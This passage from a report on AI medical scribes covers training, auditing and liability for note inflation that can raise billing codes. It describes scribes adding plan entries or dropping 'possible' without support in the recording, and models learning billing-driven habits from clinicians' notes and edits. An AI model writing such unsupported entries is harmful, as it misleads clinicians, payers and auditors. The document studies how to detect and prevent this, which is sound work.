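Some correct statements have no link, such as those describing what the rehabilitation therapists saw or measured but didn't say aloud. A scribe should keep these and mark them as the clinician's own additions.

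### Keeping "possible" in the note

A scorer that checks only whether the doctor mentioned heart failure will accept "heart failure" in the note when she said "possible heart failure". The scorer should count the stronger version as unsupported and subtract 3 points, as in the formula above. It should subtract the same amount when a scribe adds "possible" to a confirmed diagnosis, or the model may learn to hedge everything.

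The right correction may differ between products. Zhou and colleagues found that clinicians' edits made the wording less certain, and this shift was larger for one of the two scribes they studied. Clinicians in earlier interviews had suggested that drafts should be cautious by default.

### Keeping codes and prices away from the scribe

A company could also withhold all payment information from its note-writing model. The model would get the conversation and the medical history, but not billing codes, the insurer, prices or a list of diagnoses that would raise a risk score. Separate software would suggest codes after the doctor signed the note, and couldn't add text to the note.

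*Enhancing Clinical Note Generation with ICD-10, Clinical Ontology Knowledge Graphs, and Chain-of-Thought* (2025) breaks the separation by giving GPT-4 diagnosis codes to help it write the note. DeepScribe's reminders about unrecorded diagnoses would also break it, because they can change the conversation itself.

Even if a model is trained without payment data, the company's own decisions can let revenue influence its notes. If the company tries two templates at a hundred clinics and keeps the one with more revenue per visit, it has selected the notes for revenue. The separation from payment therefore has to cover the measures a company uses to choose prompts, templates and models.

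Even a strict separation fails if doctors wrote the training notes to support their bills. Suppose a second stable illness came up in 1,000 training visits, and the doctors assessed it in 400 but gave it an entry in the plan in 700, because two stable illnesses can support a 99214. A model that imitates those notes will write the entry in about 70 percent of similar visits. It has no information about payment and would pass a test of whether it writes the same note for every payer, but it has learned to write notes the way American doctors do when recording more problems can raise their pay.

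Older American notes don't solve this, since before 2021 doctors had a financial reason to write long histories and examinations. Notes from countries where payment depends less on the text might help, though they follow other local rules. Jhaveri and colleagues score the model against the conversation instead of human notes, but they use GPT-4o to select which facts to list. Kalavantavanich and colleagues trained partly on notes that Gemini drafted and GPT-5.4 polished, and those two models may have learned from American notes too.

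The more direct remedy is to have people compare a sample of training notes with the recordings and remove assessments that nobody made. This is slow, and reviewers would still have to ask the doctor who said "good" what she meant.

### Who decides what is relevant

Every method of limiting a scribe's scope depends on a judgment about what is relevant. In the Thai study, doctors helped define the six groups, but Gemini 2.5 Pro labeled the facts for training, and the researchers validated their AI judges against only one physician. Bedi and colleagues had GPT-5 decide which sentences were important, using the human-written note as a guide. If that note was written for billing, GPT-5 will treat a missing billing detail as an important omission.

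Doctors also disagree with each other. When two clinicians labeled omissions in the simulated visits, their agreement score was 0.72, where 1 is perfect. GPT-5's agreement with the clinicians was 0.66. Severity seems somewhat easier to grade. When a physician working with Fox and colleagues graded 20 missing facts, 70 percent of the grades matched the existing ones exactly and the rest were one step away. Reviewers' judgments also depend on their instructions, as they did for the strict and lenient reviewers that Fox and colleagues compared.

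Clinicians who might treat the patient next are probably the best judges of relevance. The company could hide the insurer and the codes from them and ask about each fact, "Would you miss this if you saw her next month?" If it asks instead whether the note is complete, American doctors may answer as they would for an auditor. When the labelers disagree about a fact, the penalty for including it should be small.

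### When clinicians' edits mislead

Scribe companies have a huge supply of apparent corrections because doctors edit drafts every day. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, examined 30,000 American visits documented with a commercial scribe. They estimate that more than 45 percent of the edited notes contained an addition or change that the scribe's input didn't support. The doctor may have been right to make the edit, for instance because she had seen a test result. But a model trained to reproduce her edit without having that result in its input learns to make things up.

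To test this, the researchers used GPT-5.5 to simulate doctors' edits to AI-written hospital summaries. After training on all the edits, three small models matched doctors' summaries better but became less accurate. One model's accuracy score fell from 3.39 to 1.94 on a five-point scale. Removing the unsupported edits before training mostly prevented the loss of accuracy and kept much of the improvement.

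This filter wouldn't catch billing habits. If a doctor adds "diabetes, stable, continue metformin" to the plan to justify billing code 99214, the transcript supports most of it, so the edit passes. The researchers also tried to remove edits that reflected one doctor's personal preferences. Their software agreed with experts on only 52 percent of those labels, and a billing habit that most American doctors share wouldn't look like a personal preference.

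Text that doctors leave unedited is misleading too. A busy doctor may not bother to delete a harmless extra entry, and a model that treats unedited text as approved will write more of them. Deletions are probably more useful for learning scope. According to *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation*, clinicians at Irvine mainly condensed and reorganized their drafts. A company could give deletions more weight in training and exclude any edit that followed a prompt about codes.

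### What has been tested on scribes

The FactsR experiment on filtering out irrelevant facts is still the closest thing to a test of scope on visit notes. None of the training experiments above measured whether the notes supported a lower visit level or listed fewer problems in the plan.

| Method | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Sorting facts by importance before writing | Tested on real visits to a Thai clinic, outside routine care |
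| Example notes | Tested on recorded consultations, with AI judges |
| Rewards for support and completeness | Tested on visit conversations |
| Flags for unsupported and missing statements | Tested on simulated visits and other medical documents, with a small clinician study |
| Preference pairs with controls on coverage | Tested on hospital summaries only |
| Filtering clinicians' edits | Tested on simulated edits to hospital summaries only |
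| Brevity bonus for good answers only | Tested on general writing tasks only |
| Reward with relevance and graded omissions | Proposal |
| Hiding codes, payer and revenue from the scribe | Proposal |
| Relevance labels from clinicians who can't see the payer | Proposal |

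## Auditing notes and the scores that follow from them

A hospital that buys a scribe usually can't see how the company trained it, but it can check the scribe's notes and the bills based on them. It can compare the recording with the note, the note with the code, or billing levels before and after the hospital started using the scribe, but all three comparisons could miss a false diabetes entry.

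### Three comparisons

| Comparison | What it can catch | What it can't catch |
|---|---|---|
| Recording and note | An invented examination, a lost "possible", a missing symptom | What the doctor saw, did in silence or thought |
| Note and code | A billed diagnosis or visit level that the note doesn't support | A note that overstates the visit |
| Billing before and after | A shift across thousands of visits | Whether the old level or the new one was right |

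Dai and colleagues recommend random audits that compare the audio with the signed note, to catch drift toward "chart-stuffing". Such an audit would find a heart examination that was recorded in the note but never done. But it would also flag true findings that Hossain and colleagues describe as "seen, not said", such as how a patient walks. The number of errors reviewers find will also depend on how strict their instructions are.

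Coders routinely compare the note with the code, and Medicare's audits of private plans do the same for diagnoses. GAO's July 2026 briefing, *AI for Medical Notes and Coding*, cites a developer that reports more than 95 percent accuracy for its coding software at a system of five hospitals. Even if that figure is correct, it doesn't measure whether the notes were true. Code 99214 matches a note that records two stable illnesses and a prescription, even if the doctor assessed only one of the illnesses.

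Billing trends cover far more visits than anyone could review by hand. But sicker patients, new payment rules or staff changes can also affect them.

To catch a diabetes assessment that never took place, an auditor would also have to ask the doctor, since the transcript, the note and the code all match. Keeping every version of the note also helps. *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, a Melbourne study, collected the transcript, the uncorrected AI draft and the final note for each visit. With those three documents and the bill, an auditor can tell whether the software wrote an extra entry or the doctor added it.

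### A replay audit

A replay audit would measure how much the note raises the visit level. The auditor has several notes written from the same recording, and a coder assigns a level to each. Every note describes the same conversation, so sicker patients or harder-working doctors can't explain a difference in level.

1. Choose recordings at random from visits that the practice billed by medical decision-making, not by time.
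2. On the day of each visit, before the doctor sees the draft, ask her which problems she assessed.
3. Run the recording through the scribe with its default settings, then with its most concise setting. Repeat each run a few times, since the drafts vary.
4. Give the recording to a trained human writer who hasn't seen the drafts and doesn't know the patient's insurer.
5. Remove anything that reveals the source, shuffle the notes, and have one coder assign a level to each. A second coder repeats a tenth of them to show how often coders disagree.

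Suppose the coder puts 45 percent of the human writer's notes at level 4 or 5, 46 percent of the concise AI notes and 49 percent of the default ones. The default AI notes then add four percentage points, and the hospital could remove three of them by switching to the concise setting. The doctors' answers from step 2 would show which level was right for visits where the notes were coded differently. If the doctors had usually assessed the extra problems, the human writer was leaving out billable work.

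The coder might still recognize AI prose and treat it differently. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026), an experiment on how bloated notes affect the summaries that other language models write from them, compared copied notes with versions that had the same content in AI wording. Only 2 of 24 differences were distinguishable from zero, both barely, so the wording mattered much less than the content. A replay audit could include a similar control by having an AI model reword some of the human notes without adding facts, then checking whether the coder responds to the style by assigning them a higher level.

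In this design, the human writer and the scribe both work from the visit's audio alone, which makes the comparison fair. But the writer isn't the doctor who saw the patient, and a tired doctor typing from memory might have written much less than either. The audit would therefore measure the effect of the software's choices, not the whole change since doctors stopped typing.

### A second arm for code suggestions

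Many products also suggest codes, so the audit needs a separate arm to test those suggestions. *Ambience’s compliance-first approach to documentation*, from Ambience Healthcare, describes software that suggests a visit level when the visit ends and prompts clinicians to fill gaps in the note before they sign it.

A prompt does nothing until a doctor responds to it, and someone who only heard the recording can't tell whether the doctor assessed the diabetes. This arm should therefore use new visits. The hospital would turn suggestions on for a random half of them, keep the scribe's other settings the same, and send the signed notes to the same coder. Reminders that appear before the visit belong in this arm too, because replaying a recording can't show how they changed the conversation.

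The arm should also record the level the doctor billed. In Nabla's *What better documentation reveals about E/M coding*, a physician describes finding the patient's social circumstances and the uncertainty about her symptoms in the scribe's note, which gave the physician the confidence to bill moderate complexity. Nabla says this corrected an undercoded visit, and it may have. But the case also shows that a note can change which code the doctor chooses, and an outside coder's level wouldn't capture that change.

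### What researchers have tried so far

No published study appears to have done the whole audit, but several have done about half of it. Fox and colleagues ran the same consultations through three scribes but counted errors and had no human notes. The blinded comparison UW Medicine reported and the paired notes in *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* included human notes, but the raters judged only quality.

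The largest matched set of AI and human notes comes from a scribe developer. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, a physician and an AI scribe based on Suki each wrote notes from recordings of 97 visits in five specialties, and two experts rated each note. Nobody assigned visit levels to the notes, but a coder could do so in a few days. Comparing the levels across the 97 pairs would probably detect a shift of eight percentage points if every change went upward, but it would usually miss a shift of three.

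Recordings are also available without any risk to patients' privacy. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* tested six products on visits with standardized patients, and the recordings of those visits are public. However, a scribe company could tune its product to them.

### Wisconsin's two-week checks

A single audit can go out of date quickly. Afshar and Baumann point out that the vendor controls the scribe and can update it without telling the hospital, so the tool in week 15 may not work as it did in week 2. Their team at UW Health therefore tests for changes, or "drift", every two weeks.

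The tests cover three measures: time spent in notes, work outside working hours, and the share of notes written with the scribe. Afshar and colleagues describe the procedure:

1. Take the latest month of data and split it into its first and last two weeks.
2. Run a difference-in-differences test on each measure, with clinicians still waiting for the scribe as the comparison group.
3. Apply a Bonferroni correction, which makes the threshold for significance stricter as the number of tests grows.
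4. If a difference is still significant, look for the cause and discuss it with the hospital's operational leaders.

This is a good framework, but its three measures don't include visit levels or diagnosis counts, and they can miss a coding problem. The template change cut the match between notes and diagnosis codes from 79 to 35 percent. In the same four-week window, use of the scribe fell by 6.8 percentage points, time in notes rose by 0.43 hours a day, and after-hours work rose by 0.33 hours, but the confidence intervals for all three changes included zero. A manual review of 797 visits revealed the problem. A hospital worried about billing should run the same tests on visit levels and on the number of diagnoses per patient.

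Manual review is slow, though. Professional coders at UW Health spent 598 hours on it, so the team built an automated coder from GPT-4o and used it on 30,468 visits. Its scores for how well notes supported their diagnoses correlated at 0.97 with the professionals' scores. It was weaker at finding the diagnoses themselves. For the ten most common, 88 percent of the diagnoses it named were right, but it found only 66 percent of those it should have. An auditor using such a tool to look for extra diagnoses could miss many of them.

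The comparison group is also shrinking. Afshar and Baumann report that 556 practitioners now have the scribe and that the target is 800. Once nobody is waiting for access, the method can only compare clinicians with their own past, and a change caused by a winter flu season could look like the effect of a software update.

The hospital could get around this by recording 50 visits with actors, keeping the recordings secret from the vendor, and running them through the scribe every two weeks. The recordings stay the same, so if the notes consistently gain entries in the plan, the software or its settings must have changed.

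### How many visits an audit needs

Suppose a hospital wants to detect a rise in level 4 visits from 45 to 48 percent. It accepts a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a real rise, which statisticians call 80 percent power. The standard formula gives:

visits per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.45 × 0.55 + 0.48 × 0.52) ÷ 0.03² ≈ 4,300

The 1.96 comes from the false-alarm risk and the 0.84 from the power. The difference of 0.03 is squared, so detecting a rise half as large takes about four times as many visits.

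The formula treats every visit as independent, but one doctor's visits resemble each other because she has her own patients and coding habits. If 5 percent of the variation in levels comes from differences between doctors, and each doctor contributes 100 visits, the hospital has to multiply the sample by 1 + 99 × 0.05, or 5.95. Even with an unlimited number of visits from each doctor, the hospital would need about 215 doctors per group.

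| Design | Sample needed |
|---|---|
| One test, independent visits | 4,300 visits per group |
| A test every two weeks for a year, with a Bonferroni correction | 8,600 visits per group each time |
| One test, 100 visits from each doctor | 26,000 visits from 260 doctors per group |
| Replay audit | 600 to 1,500 recordings |

A study needs more visits when each doctor's visits resemble one another. Comparing each doctor with her own past reduces this problem, because her habits affect both periods. The replay audit goes further by comparing two notes on the same visit. If the default note gets a higher level than the human one in 5 percent of visits and a lower level in 2 percent, about 600 recordings are enough to detect the net rise of three points. If careless coding raises those figures to 10 and 7 percent, the audit needs about 1,500. It would need more if the recordings came from only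 a few doctors.

The code-suggestion arm compares different visits, so it needs thousands of them. A ten-doctor clinic with 50 visits per doctor per week would take about 17 weeks to collect 4,300 visits with suggestions and 4,300 without. A small practice can't realistically run this audit alone, but several practices with the same scribe could pool their visits.

### What should trigger a review

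A hospital could reasonably open a review when any of these happens:

1. The share of level 4 and 5 visits, or the number of recorded diagnoses per patient, crosses the corrected threshold in two consecutive tests.
2. Notes from the fixed recordings gain or lose plan entries.
3. A diagnosis becomes more common but the tests, prescriptions and follow-up visits that usually go with it don't.
4. Doctors accept almost every diagnosis the software suggests.

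Decreases should trigger a review as well as increases, because a scribe that starts omitting heart failure from its notes is dangerous to patients. A trigger is only a reason to investigate, since an influx of sicker patients could also cause an increase.

*Using ambient AI in clinical consultations* (Misrai, Bruchon and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for auditing the quality of care from transcripts, and many of them would suit a billing audit. A body independent of the clinicians' managers would audit a random sample plus cases that meet set triggers. Another reviewer would step in when reviewers disagree, and clinicians could contest a finding before it went on record. Reviewers could also answer "indeterminate" when the transcript doesn't settle the matter, an option that fits the diabetes entry well.

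The results should go first to that independent body and to the compliance office. Each doctor should see the findings on her own notes, and the scribe company should get examples with the patients' identities removed. The finance department needs to know too, but it shouldn't choose the remedy, since its revenue depends on that choice.

Misrai and colleagues also want audits meant for learning to be kept separate from any disciplinary process. A billing audit can't fully maintain that separation, because federal law requires providers to return Medicare overpayments they identify. If an audit finds that 200 Medicare visits were billed too high, the hospital must repay the excess, which gives it a financial reason not to audit.

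Auditing recordings carries another risk. Misrai and colleagues warn that clinicians who expect scrutiny may start talking for the audit instead of the patient. A doctor could learn to say "I've assessed your diabetes and it's stable" at every visit, and the recording would then support the entry better than before, even though the doctor had given the diabetes no more thought.

### What the government has found

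GAO reports that few independent studies have evaluated the accuracy of AI scribes and coding tools, and that errors could lead insurers to pay too much or too little. It concludes that policymakers need more information about the tools' performance to decide how much oversight is appropriate. The briefing makes no recommendations and leaves open, among other questions, how federal agencies and insurers can oversee the tools to ensure appropriate payment. A replay audit would supply some of the missing information, and Medicare could fund one covering several products for much less than the billing shift might cost.

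### Who is liable for a signed note

Legal responsibility falls mainly on the clinician. UTHealth Houston's guide to AI scribes, *Introducing*, says the billing provider must ensure that the content is accurate and the care medically necessary. Shryock (2026) writes in *Your AI scribe is saving you time* that vendors' contracts typically limit their liability for errors in the notes. He adds that a one-click "note reviewed" statement is increasingly weak evidence that anyone reviewed the note. UCSF has no technical way to confirm that a physician read a note before signing it. Robert Wachter, who chairs its department of medicine, doubts that anyone who has just seen 49 perfect notes will read the 50th attentively.

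Dai and colleagues propose disabling automatic acceptance and requiring clinicians to actively review diagnoses and billing elements. That should help, although clicking to confirm each diagnosis can become a habit.

The main legal risk in billing Medicare is the False Claims Act, which penalizes anyone who knowingly submits a false claim to the government. "Knowingly" covers deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard as well as actual knowledge. A doctor who overlooks one wrong entry has probably made an honest mistake, but one who signs hundreds of drafts unread is in a weaker position, as is a hospital that sees an unexplained jump on its dashboard and does nothing.

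The government enforces the False Claims Act heavily in health care. National Law Review's *False Claims Act Roundup Series- Q1 2026* (2026) reports a record $6.8 billion in settlements and judgments in fiscal year 2025, 84 percent of it related to health care. But no published case under the act appears to concern an AI scribe. *Why AI scribes are a malpractice risk, according to experts* (Brady, 2026) reports that there are no public malpractice cases tied to the tools either, though a physician-attorney Brady interviewed cautions that this "doesn't mean there are zero".

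The closest case involved ordinary record software. The Department of Justice's *Vohra Wound Physicians and its Owner Agree to Pay $45M*, from November 2025, describes the government's allegation that a wound-care company programmed its software to always bill Medicare for a better-paid surgical procedure and to create false records to support it. The company settled without a finding of liability and must hire an independent organization to review its claims and information technology systems for five years. The systems review matters most, because false notes written to match false bills could pass a review of claims and records alone.

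That case was about alleged intent, so it is much harder to apply to a scribe that writes full notes by default. The better parallel for risk scores may be the settlement announced in the Department of Justice's *Medicare Advantage Provider Complete Health to Pay $14,100,000*, which resolved allegations that a provider group had caused the submission of false diagnosis codes. The settlement shows that the government pursues providers over these diagnoses, as well as the insurers that collect the payments.

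Whistleblowers are using AI to search public data for possible fraud, according to Law360's *With Data And AI, Whistleblowers Set Off An FCA Tidal Wave*, so an outsider might notice a jump in a hospital's billing before the hospital does. Some of the resulting complaints will be wrong, since a jump doesn't show that any note was false. Meanwhile, the Justice Department has revised its policy to clarify that Medicare guidance is not law. In *DOJ Policy Creates New Defense For Physicians, Health Cos*, Vela thinks this may give health care organizations a stronger basis to challenge some cases. The revision could weaken a case based on CMS's advice about the volume of documentation, but probably not one about an assessment that never took place.

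### Keeping recordings or deleting them

Auditors can replay a recording only until the company deletes it. UCLA Health keeps audio and transcripts for 14 days, and Microsoft stores them for up to 90 days, according to Oman Observer's *Your doctor is using AI to take notes. What could go wrong?* Wisconsin's method tests a month of data at a time, so with a 14-day limit, the recordings from the first half of the month would already be gone when a test finds a change.

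Keeping all recordings and transcripts also carries serious risks. *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* warns that lawyers or complaint investigators could request the recordings, which also capture details about relatives and friends who never consented. *The Ethics of AI Scribes as Epistemic Agents* adds that a transcript that differs from the signed note can put the clinician at legal risk. Auditors need that difference as evidence, so they may want transcripts kept while the hospital's lawyers want them deleted. The same paper points out that deletion can also erase the patient's own account of her illness.

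In Epstein Becker Green's *Jim Flynn and Alaap Shah Quoted in Healthcare IT News*, Flynn, a lawyer for health systems, separates the medical record from material kept for audit by asking whether an AI output materially informed or documented a clinical decision. Prompts and confidence scores may be useful to an auditor even if they don't belong next to the note, but he cautions that keeping too much creates its own legal exposure.

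Misrai and colleagues suggest a short period of restricted access to the audio, followed by permanent deletion, with transcripts kept under coded identities. But nobody can check a transcript once the audio is gone. For a billing audit, keeping a small random sample of recordings would be enough. A health system that records 25,000 visits a month could keep the audio from 600 of them, or 2.4 percent, for 90 days and delete the rest on its usual schedule. It should draw the sample before anyone sees the notes or the bills, so that nobody can choose which recordings are kept.

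Patients should consent to this use separately from the recording. Shryock reports that three Californian health systems (Sharp HealthCare, Sutter Health and MemorialCare) face proposed class actions from patients who allege that the systems recorded their visits with an AI scribe without consent. Patients who decline would drop out of the sample, and if they tend to have more sensitive illnesses, the audit will provide less information about visits like theirs.

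A hospital that won't keep audio can still keep the drafts. The University of California, Irvine preserved both the AI drafts and the signed notes through its record system's audit trail, and *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* compared them for 34,726 visits. A draft could show that the software, not the doctor, added diabetes to a plan. Without the recording, though, nobody could check whether the patient had mentioned her glucose readings.
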